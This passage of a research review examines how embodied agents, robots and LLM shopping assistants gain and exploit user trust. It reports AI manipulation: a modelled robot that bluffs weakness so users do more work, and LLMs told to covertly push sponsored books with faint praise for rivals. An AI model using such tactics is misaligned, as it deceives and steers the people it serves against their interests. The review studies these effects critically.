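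Spoken agents can still be persuasive. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people who talked aloud with an LLM changed their views more than people who had neutral control conversations, as did larger groups who typed. But the experiment did not directly compare speech with text, and the people who spoke could also read a transcript.

### Agents that copy the customer

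An agent with a moving head can copy its user's head movements, which printed words cannot do. People tend to like others who copy their posture and gestures, even when they don't notice the copying. Psychologists call this the chameleon effect. In *Digital Chameleons*, Bailenson and Yee (2005) tested whether a computer could use it too.

In one experiment, Stanford students found a digital speaker more persuasive and more likeable when it copied their head movements. The 69 students wore virtual reality helmets and saw the speaker's head and shoulders, knowing that it was a computer program. It talked for 195 seconds in favour of a campus security policy. For half the students, the speaker repeated their own head movements after a delay of four seconds. For the other half, it replayed the movements of the previous participant, so both groups heard the same argument from a natural-looking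 head that moved about the same amount.

According to Jarrett's *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too* (2005), eight students noticed the copying, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Only students in the copied group had anything to notice, so this removed nearly a quarter of that group. If those eight found the copying creepy, as seems likely, the average benefit across everyone copied would have been smaller than reported. Excluding them makes sense in a study of unnoticed mimicry, but a company using mimicry would also have to deal with customers who notice it. The students also only rated the speaker and its argument, and weren't asked to buy anything.

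The unnoticed copying is worrying because people can correct for an influence only if they know about it. A customer who hears "you have excellent taste" can recognise flattery and trust the salesperson a little less. But if the speaker copies the customer's head movements four seconds later and the customer doesn't notice, they find the speaker pleasant and may attribute this to its character or the quality of its argument. Knowing that the speaker was a computer did not protect the students, who would have needed to know that it was copying them.

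Later work suggests that people are bad at noticing when a computer copies their movements. In *Detecting digital chameleons* (Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, 2008), pairs of people tried to tell each other apart from a computer using only one kind of movement. When the computer copied them, they did worse than chance, which means they tended to mistake their own copied movements for the other person's. In a second experiment, people noticed copying more often when the agent moved like a mirror image than when it turned its head in the same direction they had or moved it along a different axis. A designer could use these findings to make copying harder to detect.

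Copying a person's face can also influence them, even in a still picture. Pacific Standard's *It’s 10 P.M. Do You Know What Your Avatar Is Doing?* describes experiments in which Bailenson blended voters' faces into a picture of a political candidate. Voters were more likely to support the candidate who partly resembled them, and none recognised their own features. A shop would need a photograph of the customer to do this, but a platform with profile pictures already has one. The experiments don't show whether a familiar-looking sales character would raise sales, since voters didn't have to spend money to support a candidate.

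Newer systems can respond to signals that users are even less likely to notice. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people wearing headsets argued aloud with a chatbot that could adapt to their heart rate and pupil size. The experimenters didn't mention this sensing until just before the third of four conversations. This kind of hidden adaptation needs sensors but not a face. The experimenters left out an avatar because a visible character would have affected how people judged the conversation.

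### A robot in the room

Unlike a character on a screen, a robot in a shop shares a space with the customer. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experiments that compared physical robots with robots on video and with animated characters. Robots were more persuasive and made a better impression when they were in the same room as the participant. When both appeared on a screen, people responded no differently to a real robot than to an animated character. Li concluded that a robot's physical body matters only when it is in the room with the person.

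The review counted the direction of each result but did not combine the effect sizes, so it does not show how much more persuasive a robot in the room is. In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, people moved books with the help of a humanoid robot, which was either beside them or on a live video link. They readily greeted and cooperated with it in both cases, but they were more likely to carry out an unusual request when it was beside them. Physical presence may therefore matter most when someone has a reason to hesitate, as a customer often does before an expensive purchase.

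More recent reviewers are less sure. In Hindi's *Do robots need bodies?* (2026), the roboticist Lionel Robert says studies disagree about whether physical presence changes how people respond to robots. He thinks it may not matter for persuasive talk, and says of the overall question, "We really do not know yet." The disagreement with Li may come partly from the tasks, since a robot needs a body to hand someone an object but not to recite an argument.

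Few experiments with robots involve real money, but *Persuasive Robotics* (Siegel, Breazeal and Norton, 2009) describes one at the Museum of Science in Boston. The researchers gave visitors five one-dollar bills for taking part. A humanoid robot then spent about five minutes explaining how it worked and discussing unequal access to technology, and asked for a donation to the laboratory that had built it. The researchers changed the robot's apparent gender by switching between recordings of a man's and a woman's voice, while keeping the same androgynous body.

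Men were more likely to donate to the robot when it had a woman's voice, while women showed little preference. On average, men gave $2.78 to the female-voiced robot and $1.96 to the male-voiced one, but the difference in amounts could have been due to chance. Visitors had received the money only minutes earlier, and people give away a windfall more easily than their wages. The result is still stronger evidence than a questionnaire, because visitors gave away real money they could have kept. Every visitor met the same body, so the result concerns only the voice. The experiment had no text or screen version, so it cannot show whether the robot raised more than a poster would have.

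Simple changes to the robot's behaviour had mixed effects. Donations hardly changed when the researchers replaced its fixed speech with one in which it asked visitors their names and a few other questions. In another part of the project, the robot offered a handshake before asking for money. MIT Media Lab's *Persuasive Robotics* reports that people were more likely to donate if others saw them shake its hand. Being watched may have mattered more than the handshake, because few people like to look stingy in front of their friends.

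A robot's apparent gender has no single reliable effect that a shop could exploit. Hospitality Net's *Gender Characteristics of Service Robots Can Influence Customer Decisions* describes research in which a robot's gender mainly affected customers who felt they had little power, and "male" robots had more influence over them. In the Boston experiment, the female voice did better, but only among men. A shop could still test several versions and keep whichever sold most to each group of customers, without understanding why it worked.

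A face and voice can also make an agent seem sure of itself. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025), in *Sense and Sensibility*, had 40 Swedish high-school students discuss true-or-false questions about electric circuits with a robot that had an expressive face. When it acted certain, it spoke faster, looked straight at the student and said things like "I'm convinced". When it acted uncertain, it paused, tilted its head and half-closed its eyes. Students ended up agreeing with the certain robot in 94.4% of cases and with the uncertain one in 71.4%.

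On those questions the robot was right, so agreeing with it was sensible. On two others it argued for the wrong answer in a neutral manner, and many students still agreed with it. Students with more experience of LLMs were more likely to do so, which counts against the idea that people become harder to influence as they get used to the technology. But the robot's words changed along with its face and voice, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from its looks, and a typed "I'm convinced" might have worked nearly as well.

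Expressive robots can also provoke resistance. Researchers in the Netherlands found in 2018 that a persuasive robot with minimal social cues caused less reactance than one with more. A robot that smiles and nods while giving advice may remind people of someone who wants something from them, while a blank face gives them less to resist. If the finding holds in shops, plain agents may steer customers most effectively, and rules that focus on lifelike faces would not cover them.

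### Avatars that recommend products

The strongest recent evidence that embodiment changes product choices comes from an experiment on packaging. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups each spoke with a different LLM-driven avatar: a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth typed to a chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. Before and after this stage, everyone chose between two equally priced products in each of four categories: snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit. One product in each pair had less packaging.

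The unnamed woman and the text chatbot are the most useful pair to compare, because both had an ordinary persona, the same facts and similar instructions. People who spoke with the woman chose 0.94 more low-packaging products afterwards than before, compared with 0.62 more for people who used the chatbot and 0.57 more for people who had no conversation. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated the woman's lead over the chatbot at 0.40 products out of four. The whale and the two celebrities did not do significantly better than the unnamed woman, so a famous face added little in this task.

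People rated the unnamed woman and the text chatbot equally credible, at 4.69 out of 7, even though the woman had more influence on their choices. Elizabeth, the exercise counsellor, was rated highly but did not change people's attitudes. Ratings of an agent are therefore an unreliable guide to its influence, and an avatar may influence people more than a text chatbot does even if a survey finds that they trust it no more.

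The cause of the effect is less clear. The avatar had a face and a voice, and its users spoke instead of typing. Everyone had to converse for at least five minutes, and because speech is faster than typing, the avatar's users may have covered more of the argument. The LLM also wrote new replies for each conversation, so the two groups did not receive the same wording. According to a software classifier, the chatbot encouraged users to reflect in 84% of passages, compared with 72% for the avatar. Some participants may also have guessed what result the researchers hoped for, and a speaking character may have made them more willing to provide it.

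Choosing the greener product cost participants nothing, because the products in each pair had the same price and nobody received them. When the researchers asked what share of a study bonus participants would pledge to a climate cause, which would have cost them money, none of the groups that had talked to an agent pledged significantly more than the group that had not. Half of the participants returned about two months later, and some of them had repeated their conversation in the meantime. By then, only the group that had talked to the whale still chose significantly more low-packaging products than the group with no conversation. In an earlier study that Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite, a virtual character also increased people's sense of presence but did not reliably lead them to choose healthier snacks.

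The avatars in this experiment promoted something many people already approve of, and no seller profited from the participants' choices. A sales agent may have to push a sponsored product that is worse for the customer. None of the experiments described here varied the embodiment of an agent with that goal. To test this, researchers could give a text chatbot and an avatar the same catalogue, then instruct each to find the best product for some customers and to favour a sponsored one for others. If the avatar sold more of the sponsored product but no more of the best one, its face and voice would be helping the seller at the customer's expense. The avatar could also sell less, because customers who sense a sales pitch may resist it more from an agent with a face.

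Part of the equipment for such a test already exists. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* describes a system that adds an avatar to a commercial voice assistant, so researchers can switch the face on or off without changing the voice or replies. They would need to pair it with an assistant whose recommendations they control, because the system doesn't alter what the assistant says.

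## How can an agent exploit a user's trust?

A customer who trusts a shopping assistant checks its advice less and tells it more. If the assistant is working for the customer, this saves time and improves the advice. A seller whose aims differ from the customer's can use the same trust to get a worse recommendation accepted and to collect details that make the next one more convincing. The agent has to gain that trust first, and researchers have tried to build it with small talk, claims of expertise and made-up personal disclosures.

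### Small talk before the money question

Rea was a life-sized animated estate agent projected on a screen at the MIT Media Lab. In *Relational Agents*, Bickmore and Cassell explain that they chose estate agency because buyers take a large risk and human agents normally chat with them a lot. Asking strangers how much money they have is intrusive, so a skilled agent works up to the question.

Rea's software did this by keeping a running score of its closeness to the customer. Each topic required a minimum score. When the score was too low for a question about money, the program made small talk until the score was high enough. In a sample conversation, Rea complains about the microphone, apologises for its voice and says it was exhausted after the last meeting with the laboratory's sponsors. It asks where the customer wants to live and how many bedrooms they need. Then it says that Boston has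 become more expensive and asks what the customer can afford. With the small talk turned down, the program asks about money in its second question.

Rea's small talk alone raised the closeness score. After many of these remarks, the program registered only that the customer had replied, not what they had said. Rea's remark about being exhausted at a meeting was also untrue. A customer who warmed to Rea would have been responding to a program that often ignored their answers.

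Bickmore and Cassell tested Rea on 18 people, mostly students, who played apartment hunters. A hidden operator chose Rea's lines from a script because the speech recognition was too slow. Rea made small talk with some participants and discussed only business with others. She asked what rent they could afford, and later showed them an apartment that cost 50% more, at a "negotiable" price. Participants then wrote down what they would pay. Someone with a budget of $1,000 a month would have seen an apartment for $1,500, and an offer of $1,200 would have counted as moving 40% of the way from the budget to the asking price.

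Small talk led extroverts to trust Rea more, raising their trust to roughly the level introverts had without it. It made essentially no difference to introverts' trust, and it had no significant effect on how much people offered for the apartment.

*Social Dialogue with Embodied Conversational Agents*, by Bickmore and Cassell, describes a second experiment with 58 people, some of whom spoke to Rea by telephone while looking at the apartments on the screen. Extroverts again trusted the visible Rea more when it made small talk, although the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Small talk made no such difference over the telephone.

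A closer look at the data showed that the people with unusual levels of trust had all met the visible Rea without small talk. Introverts trusted this version more than the others, and extroverts trusted it less. Rea often looked away and rarely smiled, so without small talk it probably seemed introverted. Bickmore and Cassell concluded that people may instead have trusted a character that resembled them, and that small talk may not have built trust at all.

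In the second experiment, extroverts offered more for the apartment when they could see Rea, and introverts offered more over the telephone, but the difference could have been due to chance and trust did not seem to explain it. Participants were pretending to rent a cartoon apartment, so they may have gone by a general impression of Rea without thinking hard about the price. The 58 participants were also split by personality, small talk and medium, which left only about seven in each group. The researchers compared these groups on dozens of ratings, so some differences would have turned up by chance.

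Together, the two experiments give weak evidence that small talk increases trust and no good evidence that it makes people pay more. In more recent experiments, small talk from an AI representative put customers off, which gives sellers further reason for caution. Matching the agent's manner to the customer's may be more useful to sellers, since an operator can tell an LLM to be reserved with one person and chatty with the next.

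### Specialist labels

An easier way to gain trust is to call the agent an expert. In one of their early experiments, Reeves and Nass showed people news and entertainment programmes on two identical television sets. They told viewers that one set was normally used for news and the other for entertainment. According to the Stanford University News Service, viewers found the news "newsier" on the news set and the entertainment more entertaining on the other. Leshner, Reeves and Nass (1998) similarly found in *Switching channels* that people rated the same news stories more highly when they supposedly came from a specialist news channel rather than a general one.

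Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, call the television result a premature cognitive commitment, meaning that people accept information when they first encounter it and do not reconsider it later. However, trusting specialists is usually sensible, and viewers may have learned from experience that specialist channels have better news. A reviewer of Reeves and Nass's book *The Media Equation* who had recently arrived from abroad thought the experiment revealed more about American television than about how people respond to technology. Either way, the viewers trusted a label that had no bearing on what they were watching.

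Shops can use such labels too. In *Effects of specialization in computers, web sites, and web agents*, Koh and Sundar (2010) had 124 people shop for wine on a site built for the experiment. They varied whether the web agent, the site and the computer each appeared to specialise in wine or be general-purpose. The labels affected how much people trusted what they saw and how long they took to decide on a purchase.

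Liew and Tan (2018), in *Exploring the effects of specialist versus generalist embodied virtual agents*, tested the idea with on-screen characters. They randomly assigned 132 undergraduates to an online store with either specialist characters for its products or one character that covered everything. Students who met the specialists thought them more expert, found the information more credible, trusted the website more and were more inclined to buy. The effects were clearer among women. In a second experiment with 122 people, Tan and Liew (2020), in *Designing Embodied Virtual Agents as Product Specialists in a Multi-Product Category E-Commerce*, used only surface cues. Each specialist introduced itself as one and covered only its own type of product, which again increased trust and the intention to buy.

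The specialist stores had several characters and the general store had one, so the number of characters could account for part of the difference. Tan and Liew attributed the increase in social presence to having several agents, and thought social presence in turn increased trust in the website. Both experiments measured what people intended to buy, not what they bought. But the technique costs almost nothing. A company can use one LLM to play a wine expert, a camera expert and a skincare expert, so a customer who consults all three gets advice from the same system.

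### Exchanging confidences

When someone confides in them, people tend to reciprocate with something similarly personal on a similar subject. These exchanges normally move gradually from harmless topics to private ones. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) tested whether a computer could use the same pattern to draw personal information out of consumers. In the first of two experiments, people's willingness to reveal intimate things depended on whether the computer offered information about itself and on the order of the questions. The second provided evidence that such an exchange can affect how consumers behave afterwards.

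As Bickmore and Cassell summarise the results, people who had exchanged increasingly personal information with a computer that used only text rated it as more attractive, gave more intimate answers and became more likely to buy a product from it. The exchange therefore gave the seller both the customer's private information and a better chance of a sale.

When people confide in someone, the listener could laugh at them or tell others, so confiding is evidence of trust. A computer program risks nothing by describing its weaknesses, and its operator can send the same confession to a million customers. A customer who confides in return reveals real private information, which the company may store. The rules of conversation that protect two people as they get to know each other protect only the company here.

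Giving an agent a face does not necessarily make people reveal more to it. Bickmore and Cassell describe a 1997 experiment by Sproull and colleagues in which people answered questions from either plain text or a female face on a screen. With the face, people wrote less, skipped more questions and presented themselves in a better light, although men revealed more to the face and women more to the text. A face may make people feel watched, and if so, a plain chat window could work better for a company that wants private details. The pooled studies in which people told computer agents about as much as they told humans also suggest that an agent doesn't need to be especially lifelike.

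The marketing paper *Learning From The Dark Web* (Thomaz, 2020) distinguishes "Buff" consumers, who are willing to share their data, from privacy-minded "Ghost" consumers, who have already shown that they would rather not. It suggests that conversational agents may help firms by nudging Ghosts to disclose more.

### Relying on an agent without checking it

According to persuasion researchers, people weigh a message's arguments when they have the time and motivation, and otherwise rely on shortcuts, such as the rule that experts are usually right. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) uses this distinction to explain how people respond to LLM-based agents. A customer who trusts an agent because it is labeled a specialist has less reason to compare prices or read the product's specifications.

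Robotics researchers call it overtrust when people rely on a machine to do things well beyond its abilities. The Swedish students who accepted a robot's wrong answers about electric circuits may be an example. But the experiment did not vary how much they trusted the robot, so some may have accepted its answers because they were unsure of the physics.

*Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics* (Carli and Najjar, 2021) distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude that depends partly on the user's emotions and past experience, while trustworthiness is a property of the machine and depends on things such as its competence. A designer can therefore increase one without the other. Carli and Najjar mention robots that talk to themselves while working on a problem. Users find these robots more competent and trustworthy, but talking through a problem doesn't prove that the robot's solution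 is correct. Other designers make robots hesitate before acting, because hesitation looks human. A customer might reasonably think that an assistant is weighing up the options when it pauses, when the company has added the pause for effect.

Rea's creators knew that their methods could serve dishonest purposes. In an article on trust, Cassell and Bickmore wrote that for making technology that is actually trustworthy, "your morals can really be your only guide". They then addressed their advice to good people whose products did what they promised, but the techniques can also work for people with bad intentions and for products that don't work as promised.

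### A model of exploited trust

An agent can also mislead people without saying anything false. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) shows this with a mathematical model of a robot that communicates only through its actions. People usually treat an action as a clue to what someone wants or can do. If a robot goes to fetch two plates and returns with one, its user will probably conclude that it has trouble carrying two. This is a sensible conclusion unless the robot brought one plate to give that impression. Losey and Sadigh define a trusting user as one who assumes that the robot's actions are not meant to influence them.

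In their example, a robot and its user set a table in two rounds. In each round, either of them can bring zero, one or two plates, but a very large penalty stops them from both carrying plates in the same round. At the end, each receives one point for every plate on the table, no matter who brought it. Each also pays for their own effort, which grows with the square of the load, so two plates cost four times as much as one. The robot's cost is 0.2 and the user's is 0.25. If N is the number of plates on the table at the end, the rewards are:

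Robot's reward = N − 0.2 × (robot's plates in round 1² + robot's plates in round 2²)

User's reward = N − 0.25 × (user's plates in round 1² + user's plates in round 2²)

The robot has both cost figures. The user knows only their own, and has a belief about the robot's, which consists of a probability for each value it might have. After seeing what the robot does, the user updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

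New probability of a cost ∝ old probability × chance that a robot with that cost would act this way

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". Trusting and suspicious users differ in how they work out the last term.

The trusting user assumes that the robot acts as if its cost were already known, so it has nothing to gain from pretending. Carrying two plates in a round is worth 2 − 4c to the robot, where c is its cost, and carrying one is worth 1 − c. The robot therefore does best to carry two plates if c is below 1/3, one if c is between 1/3 and 1, and none if c is above 1. When the robot brings one plate, the trusting user concludes that its cost is between 1/3 and 1.

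The robot's real cost is only 0.2, so an open robot brings two plates in each round and the user carries nothing. With four plates on the table, the robot gets 4 − 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 and the user gets 4.

An exploiting robot brings one plate in the first round and then stops. If the user started out thinking all costs between 0 and 1.5 were equally likely, their average estimate of the robot's cost is now 2/3, more than three times the true figure. The user takes over and carries two plates in the second round. There are three plates on the table, so the robot gets 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and the user gets 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. The robot has gained 0.4 by misleading the user, who has lost 2.

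The robot cannot make a trusting user believe just anything. It would get its highest reward, 4, if the user carried all four plates. But the user learns only from what the robot does, and the robot has to use a round to mislead them. If it brought nothing in that round, the table would have only the user's two plates and the robot would get 2. Bringing one plate instead adds to the total and still makes the robot look weak.

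The size of the user's loss depends on Losey and Sadigh's assumption that the robot does the work when carrying is easy for both sides. If the user normally did all the carrying, they would get 2 even without trickery. The assumption is reasonable for a machine that someone has bought to help them, but the model doesn't justify it.

### When suspicion helps

A suspicious user realises that the robot may choose its actions for the impression they make, and can work out which robots would gain by bluffing. A robot with cost c gets 3 − c by bluffing and 4 − 8c by carrying all four plates, so it gains by bluffing whenever c is above 1/7. When the robot carries one plate, this user can therefore infer only that its cost is between 1/7 and 1.

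This is not enough to protect a user who began with no idea of the robot's cost. If the user initially considered all costs up to 1.5 equally likely, the average estimate falls from 2/3 to 4/7, still far above the true 0.2. Of the robots that would bring one plate, only two in nine are bluffing, and the rest find two plates too costly. The suspicious user therefore still does best to carry two plates in the second round, and gets the same reward of 2 as the trusting user.

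Suspicion helps when the user already has good reason to think that carrying is easy for the robot. In Losey and Sadigh's second case, the user starts out believing that the robot's cost of carrying is probably low. Most robots that brought one plate would then be bluffing, so a suspicious user who sees a single plate isn't convinced to take over. The robot can do no better than to carry all four. A trusting user who starts with the same belief is still misled, because that user concludes from one plate that the cost is at least 1/3, however likely lower costs seemed before.

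| User | Robot's plates in each round | User's plates in each round | Robot's reward | User's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already knows the robot's cost | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting, with either starting belief | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Suspicious, all costs equally likely | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Suspicious, expects a low cost | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2.4 | 4 |

Losey and Sadigh gave the robot a goal and an accurate model of how a trusting person learns, but did not program it to deceive. Bringing one plate turned out to be the best way to reach the goal.

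Influencing the user in this way can also help them. In a simulation, a robot and a user pushed a table towards a target, and the robot began by pulling it the wrong way to get the user to take over. Both did better than when the robot pushed normally. The simulated users had begun by greatly underestimating how hard pushing was for the robot, so the pull may have corrected their mistake as well as exaggerating the truth. When the users did not learn from the robot's actions, the tactic could leave the robot worse off than ordinary pushing.

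Losey and Sadigh then tried the tactic on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a pole on a simulated moving cart. In some trials a virtual robot helped throughout. In others it deliberately unbalanced the pole at the start to make the person do more of the work. People put in more effort in those trials, but the pole stayed upright for less of the time. They also came to doubt that keeping the pole upright was the robot's goal, rating this 3.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.60 for the helpful robot. The robot was rewarded for keeping the pole upright, but also for the person's involvement.

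The volunteers were almost as confident that they understood the robot's aims when it misled them (rated 5.05) as when it did not (5.45), and the difference could easily be due to chance. People who do not realise they have misunderstood an agent have little reason to check it. But the sample of ten people was very small, and they risked only losing a game.

### From plates to products

Losey and Sadigh were considering assistive robots, and they saw a good use for the tactic in rehabilitation, where patients can come to rely too much on a machine's help. Their model applies to shopping only by analogy. Suppose a customer asks an assistant for a good camera under $500, and it shows three that cost between $450 and $490. The customer concludes that nothing cheaper is any good, just as the trusting user concluded that the robot couldn't manage two plates. But the assistant has left out a suitable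 $300 camera because the shop earns less on it, even though everything it says about the other three may be true.

A suspicious customer who knows nothing about camera prices can't tell from the list alone whether the assistant is holding something back, because an honest assistant would show the same three cameras if there were no good cheap ones. A customer who has already seen good cameras for $300 elsewhere can tell that the list is odd. By this reasoning, looking at another shop's prices would protect customers more than a general warning that the assistant has commercial interests.

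The analogy has limits. The plate game ends after two rounds, so the robot faces no consequences for its bluff, whereas a shop may lose a customer who later discovers the cheaper camera. Shoppers can also read reviews or ask a rival assistant, and a shop may rank products badly without any strategy. The analogy holds best for how the tactic arises. A company that uses records of customer responses to train an assistant to increase sales might end up with misleading short lists even if no employee asked for them.

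### What the agent gains from knowing the user

The robot's bluff works only because the robot has the user's cost as well as its own. If the user's cost were 0.5 instead of 0.25, the user would carry one plate at most, and the robot would earn less by bluffing than by carrying all four. A shopping assistant that holds back the cheap camera also needs some idea of whether the customer will pay more or give up. Customers supply much of that information themselves. Rea's experiments relied on one such answer. The operator entered the rent each person said they could afford, and Rea then asked for 50% more.

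LLM-based agents can use much more information than a user's budget. Vonschallen and colleagues divide the information available to such an agent into information about itself, the user and the situation. In studies they review, messages had more influence when an LLM adapted them to a person's personality, political ideology or moral values. In another study, agents with information about users' demographics and sense of risk were better at changing those users' views of genetically modified food.

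Their own experiment tested the three kinds of information with 113 people, who discussed fitness, nutrition and investment decisions with a GPT-4 chatbot. Participants divided resources among several options, and the researchers measured how far participants changed the division to match the chatbot's advice. Some versions of the chatbot had details about the user, including demographics, earlier conversations and how readily the person tends to conform. Some had detailed facts about the options, and some had instructions to adopt an outgoing, assertive personality.

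Information about the user and information about the options both made the advice more effective. People thought better of the agent and therefore of its message, so they followed it more closely. The assertive personality had no significant effect, but Vonschallen and colleagues caution that the experiment had limited statistical power and that this manipulation was weaker than the other two. They also used only one chatbot, and participants divided up resources in an online experiment rather than buying anything.

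The extra influence is not necessarily bad. Chatbots without the detailed facts sometimes made up recommendations, so people were often right to follow the better-informed chatbots more closely. Details about the user can also improve advice, as when a fitness plan takes account of someone's age.

A person's age and fitness help an agent work out what would suit them, but their conformity score mainly indicates how hard they are to persuade. The experiment gave the chatbot both kinds of information together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A shopping assistant with a long memory might not need a questionnaire to estimate a customer's tendency to conform, because its records would show how often they had accepted its first suggestion.

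## How far can a shopping assistant change what people buy?

Most of the experiments described so far measured trust, opinions or stated intentions. Sellers care more about which product the customer picks, and platforms earn a lot from influencing that choice. Fortune (2025) put Amazon's expected advertising revenue for that year at almost $70 billion. The most informative test of whether a chatbot can steer the choice is a Princeton University study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). Participants chose an e-book with the help of an assistant that sometimes had instructions to promote particular titles.

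### The book experiments

Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments in January and February 2026 with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. They preregistered both, recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle books, with an average price of $7.40, and picked one to receive after the study. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and someone who ignored all promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

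Some participants used an ordinary search page, which placed two sponsored books at the top of each page of ten without labelling them. Everyone else typed to an assistant that ran on one of five LLMs: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen3 235B or DeepSeek v3.2. The assistant showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. There were four versions of it:

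- The placement version put the sponsored book first but showed the original catalogue descriptions.
- The persuasion version had instructions to talk people into choosing sponsored books, and never to disclose this.
- The labelled version also tried to persuade, but the researchers warned people in advance that it would promote some products, and each of these carried a "Sponsored" label.
- The subtle version had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice any bias.

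The researchers first recorded whether each participant chose a sponsored book. They then asked whether the participant had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Participants could exchange their book for one dollar in cash. Finally, the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone reconsider the exchange.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after the debriefing |
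|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat, labelled | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chat, subtle | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself. The share of people who chose a promoted book was 22.4% with the search page and 26.8% with the chat, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Instructing the chat assistant to persuade made a very large difference. With the placement version, about 73 people in 100 chose an unpromoted book, and the persuasion version cut that number by nearly half.

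All five models followed the instruction. People chose sponsored books 47.6% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5, with the other three models in between. The differences between models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But each model talked to only about 80 people in each version, so the experiment could have missed fairly large differences.

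The search page is a weak baseline for judging the persuasive chatbot. It moved sponsored books up the list but gave no reasons to buy them, whereas the chatbot wrote its own slanted description of every book. Salvi and colleagues did not test a search page with equally slanted descriptions, so their results show that an LLM can write effective sales pitches, but not that people have to converse with it for the pitches to work.

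### Noticing the steering

Fewer than a quarter of the people who used the persuasion version noticed any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it favoured, since 80% of the books they named were sponsored. On the search page, only 24% of the books people named were sponsored, about what guessing would produce.

Salvi and colleagues combined the two answers into one score, the share of the books a person named that were sponsored. Anyone who had noticed nothing scored zero. The average was 17.9% for the persuasion version and 9.5% for the subtle one. It was only 2.9% for the search page and 3.6% for the placement version, but those versions had less to notice, because only the order of the books favoured the sponsor.

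The warning and labels raised the score to 35.1%, but they did not reliably protect people's choices. The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower than with the persuasion version. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of one, so the labels may have helped somewhat. This comparison is also less reliable than the others, because the people who saw labels took part in February and those who used the persuasion version took part in January.

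Of the people who had been warned and could see the labels, 60% reported no bias, which seems odd. Some may have thought that a promotion the shop had openly declared did not count as bias. If so, they were more aware of the promotion than their answers suggest, and many followed the recommendation anyway. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but did not use them to judge what the chatbot said. The chatbot also made much the same arguments as it did without labels, except that it occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

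People expect labels to affect them more than this. In a survey by the marketing company Quad and The Harris Poll, 75% of Americans said they would trust AI shopping less if results were sponsored, according to BriefGlance's *AI Shopping Trust Plummets as Consumers Reject Sponsored Results*. Chain Store Age reported that the poll covered 2,180 adults in February 2026, the same month Salvi and colleagues tested their labels. Both results can be true, because someone can trust an assistant less and still pick the book it describes best.

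Hiding the persuasion reduced sales more than labelling it did. With the subtle version, 40.7% of people bought sponsored books, compared with 55.5% with the labelled version. A company legally required to label its advertising could comply and still keep most of the benefit of a persuasive assistant.

### Faint praise for the rivals

To learn how the models persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues examined 1,207 conversations from the persuasion, labelled and subtle versions. They listed eleven techniques, six that make a book more appealing and five that make it less so. Three newer LLMs then checked every description for each technique, and the researchers counted a technique as present only if all three LLMs agreed that it was.

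In the persuasion version, the models used superlatives and emotional language far more often for sponsored books than for other books, a gap of 96 percentage points. They also tied sponsored books to the reader's own tastes more often (65 points) and made more claims about critical acclaim that nobody could check against the catalogue (43 points). Demonstrably false claims were rare, with a gap of 3 points. The models gave the other books more caveats and warnings (55 points) and more flat descriptions that offered no reason to be interested (42 points). On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about another book.

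Suppose a reader asks for a slow, character-driven mystery set in a small town, and the assistant finds five that fit, including a sponsored one called *The Lamp at Corrie Point*. The assistant writes that someone who enjoys patient storytelling will feel at home in the sponsored book, and spends four sentences on the widow who keeps the lighthouse. It describes another book only as "a detective novel set in a fishing village" and a third as "nicely written, but it takes a while to get going". When the reader asks whether the third is worth a try, the assistant replies that it might be, "though I'd start with *Corrie Point* if you want to be hooked early". Every statement could be true, but the assistant counts slowness against only the third book, even though the reader asked for a slow one.

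Playing down the other books predicted success better than praising the sponsored one did. Salvi and colleagues estimated that people chose a sponsored book 21 percentage points more often when the model gave caveats only about the other books than when it spread caveats evenly. The difference was 19 points for describing only the other books flatly and 12 points for connecting only the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. Superlatives showed no clear relationship with success, but the models used them in almost every conversation, leaving few without them for comparison.

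These figures are correlations, because the models decided when to use each technique. Sometimes the sponsored book would have suited the reader best, so the model could fairly point out the drawbacks of the other four, but the reader would probably have chosen the sponsored book anyway. The ranking of techniques is also fragile, because no single technique remained statistically significant after correction when Salvi and colleagues added measures of style, such as word count and how confident the text sounded. Flat descriptions are also short, so the effect of flatness is hard to separate from the effect of length.

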